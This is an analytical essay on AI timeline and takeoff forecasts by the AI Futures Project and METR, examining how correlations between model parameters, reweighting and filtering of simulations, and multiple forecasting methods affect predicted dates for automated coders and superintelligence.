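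He doesn't give a new requirement, but the effect could be large. In the example above, a horizon of 3 years takes 42 months to reach with doublings that speed up and 75 months with steady ones. If the requirement under steady doublings were a horizon of only one month, reaching it would take 46 months, and the gap between the two growth shapes would shrink from 33 months to 4.

The doubling time is also hard to separate from the growth shape. Horizons have doubled faster since 2024, and Kokotajlo gives two possible reasons. The speed-up could be the start of the acceleration he expects before horizons become infinite. He thinks a more likely reason is that companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which AI practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They can't keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute, so growth should fall back towards its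 earlier rate. A short doubling time today suggests even shorter ones later if the first explanation is right, but longer ones if the second is. If both explanations are plausible, the correlation between doubling time and growth shape could be close to zero even though the two inputs are strongly dependent.

The effective compute required for an AC may also be correlated with AI's taste when the AC arrives, which the forecasters estimate as a separate input. With the model's median settings, AI's taste grows by 0.248 doublings for each doubling of effective compute. Going from the median researcher's taste to a top researcher's, which is 3.7 times as high, therefore takes about 7.6 doublings of effective compute, or a 200-fold increase. If coding turned out to need 200 times as much effective compute as expected, for reasons unrelated to taste, an AC that should have had a median researcher's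 taste would arrive with a top researcher's. The AI Futures Project recognises that takeoff starts faster when AI's taste is good relative to its coding. Its post doesn't mention a correlation between the AC's taste and the effective compute it requires, though a positive one would make some late takeoffs faster.

### When better taste is enough

After AI has taken over all the research, progress can accelerate even if compute stays fixed and coding no longer improves. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Whether it happens depends on β and on m, the number of doublings in AI's taste per doubling of effective compute.

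With compute fixed, effective compute grows in proportion to software efficiency, S, so taste grows as S^m. If nothing else adds to research effort, the law of software progress becomes:

S′/S = constant × S^(m−β)

The growth rate of software rises over time if m is above β and falls if m is below it. The forecasters track b, the time that each doubling of taste takes compared with the one before:

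b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With the medians of 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, b is about 1.2. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes 1.2 years and the one after that 1.44. In *AI 2027*, b was about 0.7 with median parameters, so the second and third doublings would take 0.7 and 0.49 years, and progress would become infinite after three years and four months if nothing limited it.

The median run in the new model thus has no taste-only singularity, but 38% of runs have one. This percentage depends on how m and β vary together, because b depends only on their ratio. The post doesn't mention any correlation between them.

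The table below is an illustration and doesn't come from the model. In it, m and β have lognormal distributions with the published medians and the same spread. That spread is chosen so that m exceeds β 38% of the time when the two are independent, and it stays fixed as the correlation changes.

| Correlation between m and β | Chance that m is above β | Chance that m is more than twice β |
|---|---|---|
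| −0.5 | 40% | 17% |
| 0 | 38% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 25% | below 1% |

A positive correlation makes the ratio less variable, and since the median is below the threshold, fewer runs exceed it. If the median were above the threshold, a positive correlation would make acceleration more likely. The right-hand column changes most because it measures the tail. When m is twice β, b is 0.71, close to the *AI 2027* value, so this correlation could matter a good deal to anyone who worries mainly about very fast takeoffs. The illustration understates that tail, since b is below 0.7 in 11% of runs in the independent case here, compared with 17% in the actual model.

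The correct sign of the correlation between m and β isn't obvious. If AI research is easier than it looks, taste should improve quickly and ideas should run out slowly, which means a high m and a low β. But both parameters also depend on how fast effective compute has grown in the past, which nobody knows precisely. Suppose software efficiency and effective compute grew twice as fast as a forecaster thought, while researchers put in the same effort and AI's taste improved by the same amount. Each doubling then took half as much extra effort and brought half as much improvement in taste, so β and m should both be half as large. This kind of error leaves their ratio unchanged, but a forecaster who draws m and β independently will wrongly treat it as uncertainty about whether progress accelerates.

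Many runs without a taste-only singularity still reach ASI quickly because compute keeps growing and coding keeps improving, so the threshold doesn't sharply separate fast takeoffs from slow ones. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that ASI follows the AC within a year and a 43% chance that it follows within three years.

### Do early coders mean fast takeoffs?

The AI Futures Project examined the runs that reach an SC in 2027 to see how timelines and takeoff are related. Doublings shorten more sharply than in *AI 2027* in 35% of those runs, compared with 17% of all runs. Runs in which doublings shorten this sharply are therefore about 2.6 times as likely as other runs to reach an SC in 2027.

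Earlier runs tend to accelerate more sharply, but the relationship is fairly loose. If earliness and sharpness both follow bell curves, and the 2027 runs are the earliest 5% to 10%, a correlation of about 0.3 would produce the observed relationship. Nearly two thirds of the 2027 runs still accelerate less than *AI 2027* did at its median.

The result also narrows the apparent disagreement between the two models. The *AI 2027* takeoff model assumed that an SC would arrive in March 2027, so its runs are best compared with the new model's 2027 runs. About half of the old model's runs must have had a b below its median. The new model's share is 33 percentage points lower across all its runs, but only 15 points lower across the runs that reach an SC in 2027. More than half of the apparent disagreement about acceleration therefore comes from comparing takeoffs that start in 2027 with takeoffs that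 start at any time.

The AI Futures Project gives two causes for the link. Some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the SC, and the specified correlations tie progress in coding to progress in taste. The post doesn't say how much each contributes. Rerunning the model with the specified correlations set to zero would separate them, but nobody appears to have published such a run. The split matters because the first cause follows from the model's equations, while the second is a judgement other forecasters might not share.

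In the AXRP interview, Lifland called takeoff speed "quite correlated" with the time until full coding automation. He reasoned that if AI automates coding early, the remaining steps will probably take less compute and research too. He and Kokotajlo gave much the same reason in 2025.

### Several ways to reach 2040

Kwa found another link by moving the model's sliders. When he changed the factor for successive time-horizon doublings from 0.90 to 1.00, the time from the AC to ASI rose from 2.7 years to over four years. He had understood that time horizons mattered only until the AC arrives.

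One of the modellers guessed that the later start was responsible. The model expects the growth of compute to slow down, so a takeoff that begins later gets less help from new chips. Growth in the human workforce slows too, though this matters less. If the guess was right, any change to the horizon inputs that delayed the AC to the same date should give the same takeoff, so the modeller tried several:

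| Settings changed | AC | ASI | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling factor of 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Current doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Longest allowed AC horizon, doubling factor of 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 | about 4 years |
| Same, with a current doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

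The takeoffs are almost identical, as the modeller had predicted, but the test can't show that compute growth is the reason. As the modeller pointed out in a later edit, these inputs only set the effective compute that an AC requires. Any settings that give the same requirement will give the same takeoff, whatever the mechanism. A higher requirement also stretches the S-shaped automation curve, which changes how efficiently AI does coding tasks when takeoff begins. The modeller still thought that compute growth had the larger effect, but said that checking this would take more work. One way to check would be to repeat the test with compute growth held constant.

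The model's equations give the guess some support. With median settings, once coding labour is so plentiful that only compute limits the pace of experiments, each doubling of compute makes software progress about 1.9 times as fast by improving taste and allowing more experiments. Each doubling of software efficiency slows progress by about 5%, because the gain in taste doesn't quite make up for ideas getting harder to find. Nearly all the acceleration in such a takeoff therefore comes from new chips. Ignoring the small drag from software, software progress after three years is more than six times as fast if compute doubles every year, but less than twice as fast if compute doubles only once.

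This link is separate from the one in the comparison of 2027 runs. The horizon inputs don't affect m or β, so b was the same in all the modeller's tests. Because b measures what happens with fixed compute, the 17% and 35% figures leave out the effect of slowing compute growth. The correlation between the AC's date and takeoff length could therefore be stronger than they suggest.

### More compute in later takeoffs

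Kokotajlo isn't sure the model is right to link short timelines with fast takeoffs. Part of him expects takeoff to be extremely fast if it comes late, because of the "vast amounts of compute that will have piled up". He also expects the first methods that reach the milestones to use compute inefficiently, which leaves plenty of room for quick improvement.

The Kwa exchange was about how fast compute is growing when takeoff starts, while Kokotajlo's argument is about how much compute there is at that point. A company in 2040 could have far more chips than one in 2028 but be adding to them more slowly.

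In the model, a large stock of compute speeds up software progress only if software hasn't already made the gains that the compute allows. When coding labour is plentiful, research effort grows with experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, so ten times the compute gives about 4.5 times the effort, and software at first improves 4.5 times as fast. With a β of 0.315, growth returns to its original rate once software efficiency has risen about 115-fold, because further gains become harder. The company will have been using its growing stock of chips for research all along, so some of that rise may already have happened.

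Kokotajlo's argument therefore works best if the first AC uses a new method that researchers haven't spent years making efficient. For example, if AI needs a new way of learning from experience and someone discovers it in the late 2030s, companies could apply an enormous stock of chips to a method whose easy improvements were all still to be found, so takeoff would be fast even though the AC came late. If the AC is late because existing methods take longer than expected, researchers will already have found most of the easy improvements.

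Nobody has put probabilities on these two cases, and the model has no input for a change of method. Combining the two cases would weaken the overall correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff, and could reverse it among the latest arrivals. In his takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo moves some probability from the slow end of the model's range to the fast end, but he doesn't say how much of that probability is for late arrivals.

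### Why the dates moved by three to five years

With all inputs at their medians, the AI 2027 time horizon model gives an SC in January 2027 if doublings speed up and in September 2028 if they don't. The new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the larger difference, of about five years:

| Change | Delay | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the SC | about 2 years | Feedback |
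| Experiments need compute | about 1 year | A new link between compute and software |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year | Single inputs |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizon growth | about 1 year | Single inputs |

Feedback accounts for the largest delay. Besides omitting diminishing returns and having an interpolation bug, the April 2025 model interpolated AI's help before the SC more optimistically, which mattered about as much as the bug.

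The year attributed to experiment compute also concerns dependence, because compute becomes a shared input to training and software research. In the old model, slower compute growth held back training runs but didn't affect software research. Now it also limits experiments, so hardware and software progress slow down together. It is hard to say exactly how much each change contributed, because slower compute growth causes a longer delay when experiments need compute. The year attributed to slower growth therefore depends partly on the order of the changes.

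The specified correlations between coding and taste can't explain any of the five-year difference, because the breakdown compares single runs with every input at its median. The correlations could affect the medians of the full simulations, but those medians are also about five years apart, so the correlations probably had little effect on the central date.

The new model's median takeoff is slower than the AI 2027 model's, mainly because the forecasters now estimate how quickly AI's research taste improves from how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures. They still give a 38% chance that takeoff is at least as fast as the old model's median. Very fast and very slow takeoffs have both become less likely, which the AI Futures Project attributes to growth in compute. The old model held compute fixed, so a run with poor returns to research could stall for decades, whereas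 in the new model added compute keeps such a run progressing.

Lifland moves the model's median date for the AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He also raises the chance of ASI within three years of the AC from 43% to 60%, mostly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo (2026) explains in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that in April 2026 both forecasters moved their AC medians earlier by about a year and a half.

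Lifland's December adjustments make the AC later and takeoff faster, although in the model later ACs tend to come with slower takeoffs. He justifies each adjustment separately, and the post doesn't specify how the adjusted forecasts are correlated, so readers have to assume a correlation to estimate the chance of both an early AC and a fast takeoff. Lifland gives a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027 and a 30% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. The chance of both is 3% if they are independent, about 5% if their correlation is 0.3, and 10% if the earliest ACs always come with the fastest takeoffs.

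## Simpler models and combined methods, 2026

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which allow far more correlations than its forecasters could judge one by one. In 2026, Thomas Kwa responded to this problem by building a much smaller model, and the AI Futures Project responded by starting to forecast the same milestone with several methods and compare the answers.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

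METR published Kwa's model as a research note in February. It keeps the loop in which effective compute automates research and research raises effective compute, but drops time horizons and research taste. Two equations remain:

S′ = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (H/(C × S))^v)

As before, S is software efficiency, L is human research labour and f is the automated share of research tasks. C is computing power, and H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks. v measures how quickly added capability turns into automation, and 1/v is the automation slowness. At a slowness of 3.6, effective compute must grow 37-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%.

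| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Automation slowness, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns to labour and compute, α+ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

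Kwa calls these "basically educated guesses". The independent draws come from triangular distributions, whose probability rises to a peak and then falls to zero, both in straight lines. Automation never reaches 100% in this model, so Kwa forecasts when it will reach 99%. The note gives the median date as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.

### Dependence from the choice of inputs

The exponents α and ζ are dependent because Kwa samples their sum and labour's share of that sum. If the sum is 0.9 and labour's share is 0.2, α is 0.18 and ζ is 0.72. Raising the share to 0.3 raises α to 0.27 and lowers ζ to 0.63. If the triangular distributions for the sum and the share both peak at their midpoints, the correlation between α and ζ is about −0.65.

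This excludes combinations that Kwa considers unreasonable. Across all runs, α ranges from 0.10 to 0.35 and ζ from 0.52 to 0.88. Independent draws from those ranges could add up to as much as 1.23, in which case doubling both labour and compute would more than double research output. Drawing the sum directly caps it at 1. The share hardly affects the forecast, because automation and chip growth make both labour and compute grow quickly.

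Kwa's model also ties several inputs to present conditions. It calculates H from the slowness and the share of tasks already automated, rather than drawing it from a distribution. If AI could do 25% of tasks in January 2026, H is about five times that month's effective compute when the slowness is 1.5, and about 100 times when it is 4.2. Every run also starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year, so human research must be less productive in runs where AI already helps a lot. GATE's online version also sets the current growth rate and derives the rest.

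The fivefold rate is also a weak point, because METR's note lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties in timelines but uses a single value for it. If that value were treated as uncertain, it would be a shared variable affecting both β and the slowness. If software has improved faster than Kwa thinks, while research effort and automation grew as observed, then each gain in efficiency took less effort, so β should be lower, and brought less automation, so the slowness should be higher.

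### The chance of a date after 2036

Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would take both a high slowness and a high β. This conclusion comes from a sensitivity analysis that varies one input at a time and draws the others from their usual distributions. The median date doesn't reach 2036 until the slowness exceeds 3.6, and setting β to 0.9 only moves it to 2034.

The note gives the ends of each range but not where the triangular distributions peak. If, for illustration, they peak in the middle, the slowness is above 3.6 in about 10% of runs and β is above 0.9 in about 4%. Both happen in 0.4% of runs if the draws are independent, and in 4% if they are perfectly linked.

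But the model doesn't strictly need both. The next table shows a rough calculation from Kwa's two equations, with all other inputs held at the middle of their ranges.

| Date of 99% automation | β of 0.65 | β of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowness of 2.85 | Early 2033 | Late 2034 |
| Slowness of 3.6 | Late 2035 | Early 2038 |

With a slowness of 4.2, the top of the range, the date is already about 2038 at a β of 0.65. Many runs can therefore pass 2036 with only one extreme input, or with two moderately high ones. Counting all of them gives larger probabilities than the joint tail does:

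| How slowness and β go together | Both above Kwa's thresholds | 99% automation after 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 0.4% | about 5% |
| Always high together | 4% | about 14% |

Perfect dependence makes the joint tail ten times as likely, but a late date only about three times as likely. It isn't clear whether the real dependence is positive or negative. If AI research is harder than it looks, slowness and β should both be high, but an error in measuring algorithmic progress would push them in opposite directions.

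Kwa makes an exception for a world in which AI progress "hits a wall", with compute and labour growth slowing around 2030, no new architectures, and nothing new worth spending money on. In this scenario, several inputs turn out unfavourably together. The model can't produce a probability for it because labour and compute follow the same paths in every run.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

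The AI Futures Project had relied on time horizons to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder (AC) requires. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

The uplift method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies today. A simple version assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. With these values, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so an AC arrives in May 2028.

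Today's uplift and its doubling time may not be independent, since both rest partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. The median answer was 1.25 for a model released in September 2025, and the average was 4 for one that staff started using the following February. If every survey exaggerates the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. If only the recent answers are inflated, today's uplift is too high and the doubling time too short. The table shows how much the second possibility matters, assuming that the September figure was correct:

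| Uplift in August 2026 | Wait for an AC if the gain doubles every 5 months | Wait if the doubling time is inferred from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 26 months | 58 months |
| 2 | 21 months | 23 months |
| 3 | 16 months | 12 months |

Linking the two inputs hardly changes the middle case, but it makes the range more than four times as wide.

Other evidence on uplift is inconclusive. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output. This calculation uses fixed inputs, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with it. An earlier METR study of programmers found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low because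 people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

In the full model, the time horizon and revenue versions set the AC requirement first and then fit the coding automation curve to it. In the uplift version, today's uplift and its growth rate determine the curve, and the AI Futures Project reads the AC requirement off it. The requirement therefore can't conflict with the current growth of uplift.

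The forecasters fit a curve to the leading AI company's annualised revenue and guess what level would correspond to an AC. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but they expect that to slow and use median growth rates of five- to sevenfold a year. At fivefold a year, revenue takes 17 months to grow tenfold instead of 12.

Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model mixes the results. Kokotajlo gives uplift about half the weight, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's post that quotes the model's website.

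### How independent are the three methods?

All three methods give similar dates for an AC. Kokotajlo was struck that they did so "independently", and this made him slightly more confident. He says he only guessed the parameters and didn't know what dates they would produce. That reduces the risk that he chose inputs to get a particular answer, but it doesn't make the methods' errors independent.

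If three equally reliable estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is √((1+2ρ)/3) times that of a single estimate. Averaging reduces a standard deviation of two years to 1.2 years if the errors are independent, 1.6 if their correlation is 0.5, and almost 1.9 if it is 0.8. A mixture, like Cotra's mixture of anchors, doesn't include this reduction, so Kokotajlo had to add the extra confidence by hand.

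The methods share the model's path of future effective compute. An error in today's growth rate mostly cancels out, because the forecasters use the same rate to convert each trend into effective compute and back into dates. But a later slowdown would delay every method's date. If each method puts an AC 15 months away at the current pace, and effective compute then grows at two thirds of that pace, all three estimates slip to 22.5 months and still agree. The methods also share the model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

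The same forecaster, Kokotajlo, also chose the uplift, horizon and revenue that he thinks an AC requires, and someone who expects an AC soon may set all three a little low. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that the forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters.

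Some errors affect only one method. Readers of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that revenue can rise because of vendor financing, or fall because of competition, without any change in what AI can do. Time horizons have their own measurement errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long METR's tasks take people, which widened the confidence intervals for time horizons by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about four months.

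Kokotajlo also compares actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate the two raised to about 75% by July. Stretching the scenario to match gives an AC in mid-2027, which led Kokotajlo to move his forecast one month earlier. One of the measures is AI's uplift to software research, so this evidence overlaps with the uplift method.

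Taken together, the agreement justifies a small increase in confidence, which is what Kokotajlo made. It mostly shows that his views on horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with each other. The three forecasters, using the same model, still disagree by more than two years:

| Median date of an AC (80% interval) | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | – | Mid-2032 |
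| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | About the start of 2031 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |

The rows aren't fully comparable. From August, the forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which the forecasters hadn't made clear before. The April row comes from Kokotajlo's post that month, in which he says only that Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount to his own. Outside the project, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to just under 30%. Kokotajlo draws on Greenblatt's estimates of uplift and its growth, so their forecasts aren't independent either.

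### Correcting a double count

The August update also fixed an error that counted AI's contribution to research twice. The old code assumed that research was currently progressing as fast as it would with humans alone. Once AI began to speed up research noticeably, this assumption made the model underestimate recent growth in effective compute, and therefore how much effective compute each gain in time horizon required. The model then applied this relationship to a future in which AI does help, so it predicted the AC too early. The AI Futures Project doesn't say how far the fix moved the dates.

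The model now also accounts for the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Reweighting whole simulations

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident about early dates. It gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which Halstead reduced to 60% and 80%. Halstead then carried the change over to later milestones by giving each complete simulation a new weight. With only three periods, the weights would be:

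| AC arrives | Share of the model's runs | Halstead's probability | Weight of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| From then to January 2035 | about 20% | 20% | about 1 |
| Later | about 10% | 20% | about 2 |

Each run keeps its own takeoff, so late ACs are still followed by the kinds of takeoff the model gives them. Suppose takeoff is fast in 70%, 50% and 30% of the runs in the three periods. After reweighting, the chance of both an AC by 2030 and a fast takeoff is 60% × 70%, or 42%. Takeoff is fast in 58% of cases overall, so drawing AC dates and takeoff speeds independently would give only 60% × 58%, or 35%. It would also raise the chance of a late AC followed by a fast takeoff from 6% to 12%. Lifland's December adjustments did not specify how the two were linked.

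Reweighting assumes that the problems behind Halstead's later AC forecast would affect takeoff in the same way as the delays already in the model. Halstead's reasons include unknown problems and the possibility that AI's poor judgement or misalignment will hold back coding. These problems might slow takeoff more than the modelled delays do, or they might end before takeoff starts.

Before reweighting, Halstead put limits on the length of takeoff, measured up to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each run drew a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability, to allow for AI speeding up hardware research. A quarter of runs also got a minimum of six months, to allow for unforeseen steps that can't be hurried. These limits seem to be independent of when the AC arrives. The maximum shortens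 only long takeoffs, which are more common after late ACs, so it probably weakens the link between the AC's arrival date and takeoff length that the reweighting preserves.

Adjusting the forecast for each milestone separately can produce contradictions that reweighting a model's runs avoids. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post noticed that Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was December 2028, a month after his median for TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. TED-AI should presumably not arrive before the SAR. If the SAR comes first in every run, reweighting the runs cannot reverse the order of the medians.

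### Filtering simulations in November

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. The agreement between the three methods had not made this surprise less likely, because all three used the same model of how AI speeds up research.

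The forecasters responded by keeping the model's input distributions but discarding every run that didn't match the new estimate. The remaining runs have a median SAR date of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the forecast later, because most runs that match only the November figure grow faster than the two figures together imply. Between May and November, the speed-up's excess over 1 grows from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months.

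Filtering makes inputs dependent even if the model first drew them independently, much as Davidson's redrawing rule did. A run with one unfavourable input passes only if other inputs make up for it. Fewer than one run in 25 passes, so the forecast depends on a part of the distribution that the forecasters had considered very unlikely. Correlations between inputs matter most there, because they determine whether the passing runs have one extreme value or several fairly high ones. A result this unexpected also suggests that the model may be wrong, in which case even the best-fitting runs may be misleading. Lifland and colleagues look for such faults in the same post but call that analysis highly preliminary.

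They also report several simpler forecasts:

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Growth of software research uplift relative to general capability | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |

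Research taste has two dates because one calculation includes uncertainty about its parameters and the other does not. The methods again agree fairly well, and they again share sources, since much of the evidence is about one company over a few months. All the forecasters now expect a SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

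### Objections to the November forecast

*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the forecast credits AI with progress that came from computing power. Calculations that attribute the acceleration to AI tend to assume that compute for experiments grew at its usual rate. But when AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more compute, so productivity and compute should rise together. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, with no change in how much AI helps.

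The argument is convincing about the direction of the effect, but less so about its size. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.24 accounts for about 31% of a doubling in the pace of progress, and METR had already attributed about 20% to causes other than AI. Tadepalli expects compute to matter roughly as much as AI's help, but for that to be true, the increase in compute would have to be much larger or the overall acceleration smaller.

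Reports of very high uplift have also been criticised. In Greenblatt's model, a sevenfold speed-up of research labour is enough to produce an overall acceleration of about 1.6. Tadepalli calculates that such a speed-up would also mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12. However, OpenAI asked them to compare its latest AI with an older one, GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out whatever help the older AI already gave.

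The last objection is that filtering whole runs also brings TED-AI forward, even though METR's evidence is about the automation of AI research. This happens because, in the model, a company that automates AI research soon automates everything else. People with long timelines often reject that step because they expect progress beyond AI research to depend on data from other fields, which takes time to collect. Someone with that view could accept the filtered date for a SAR and barely change their date for TED-AI.
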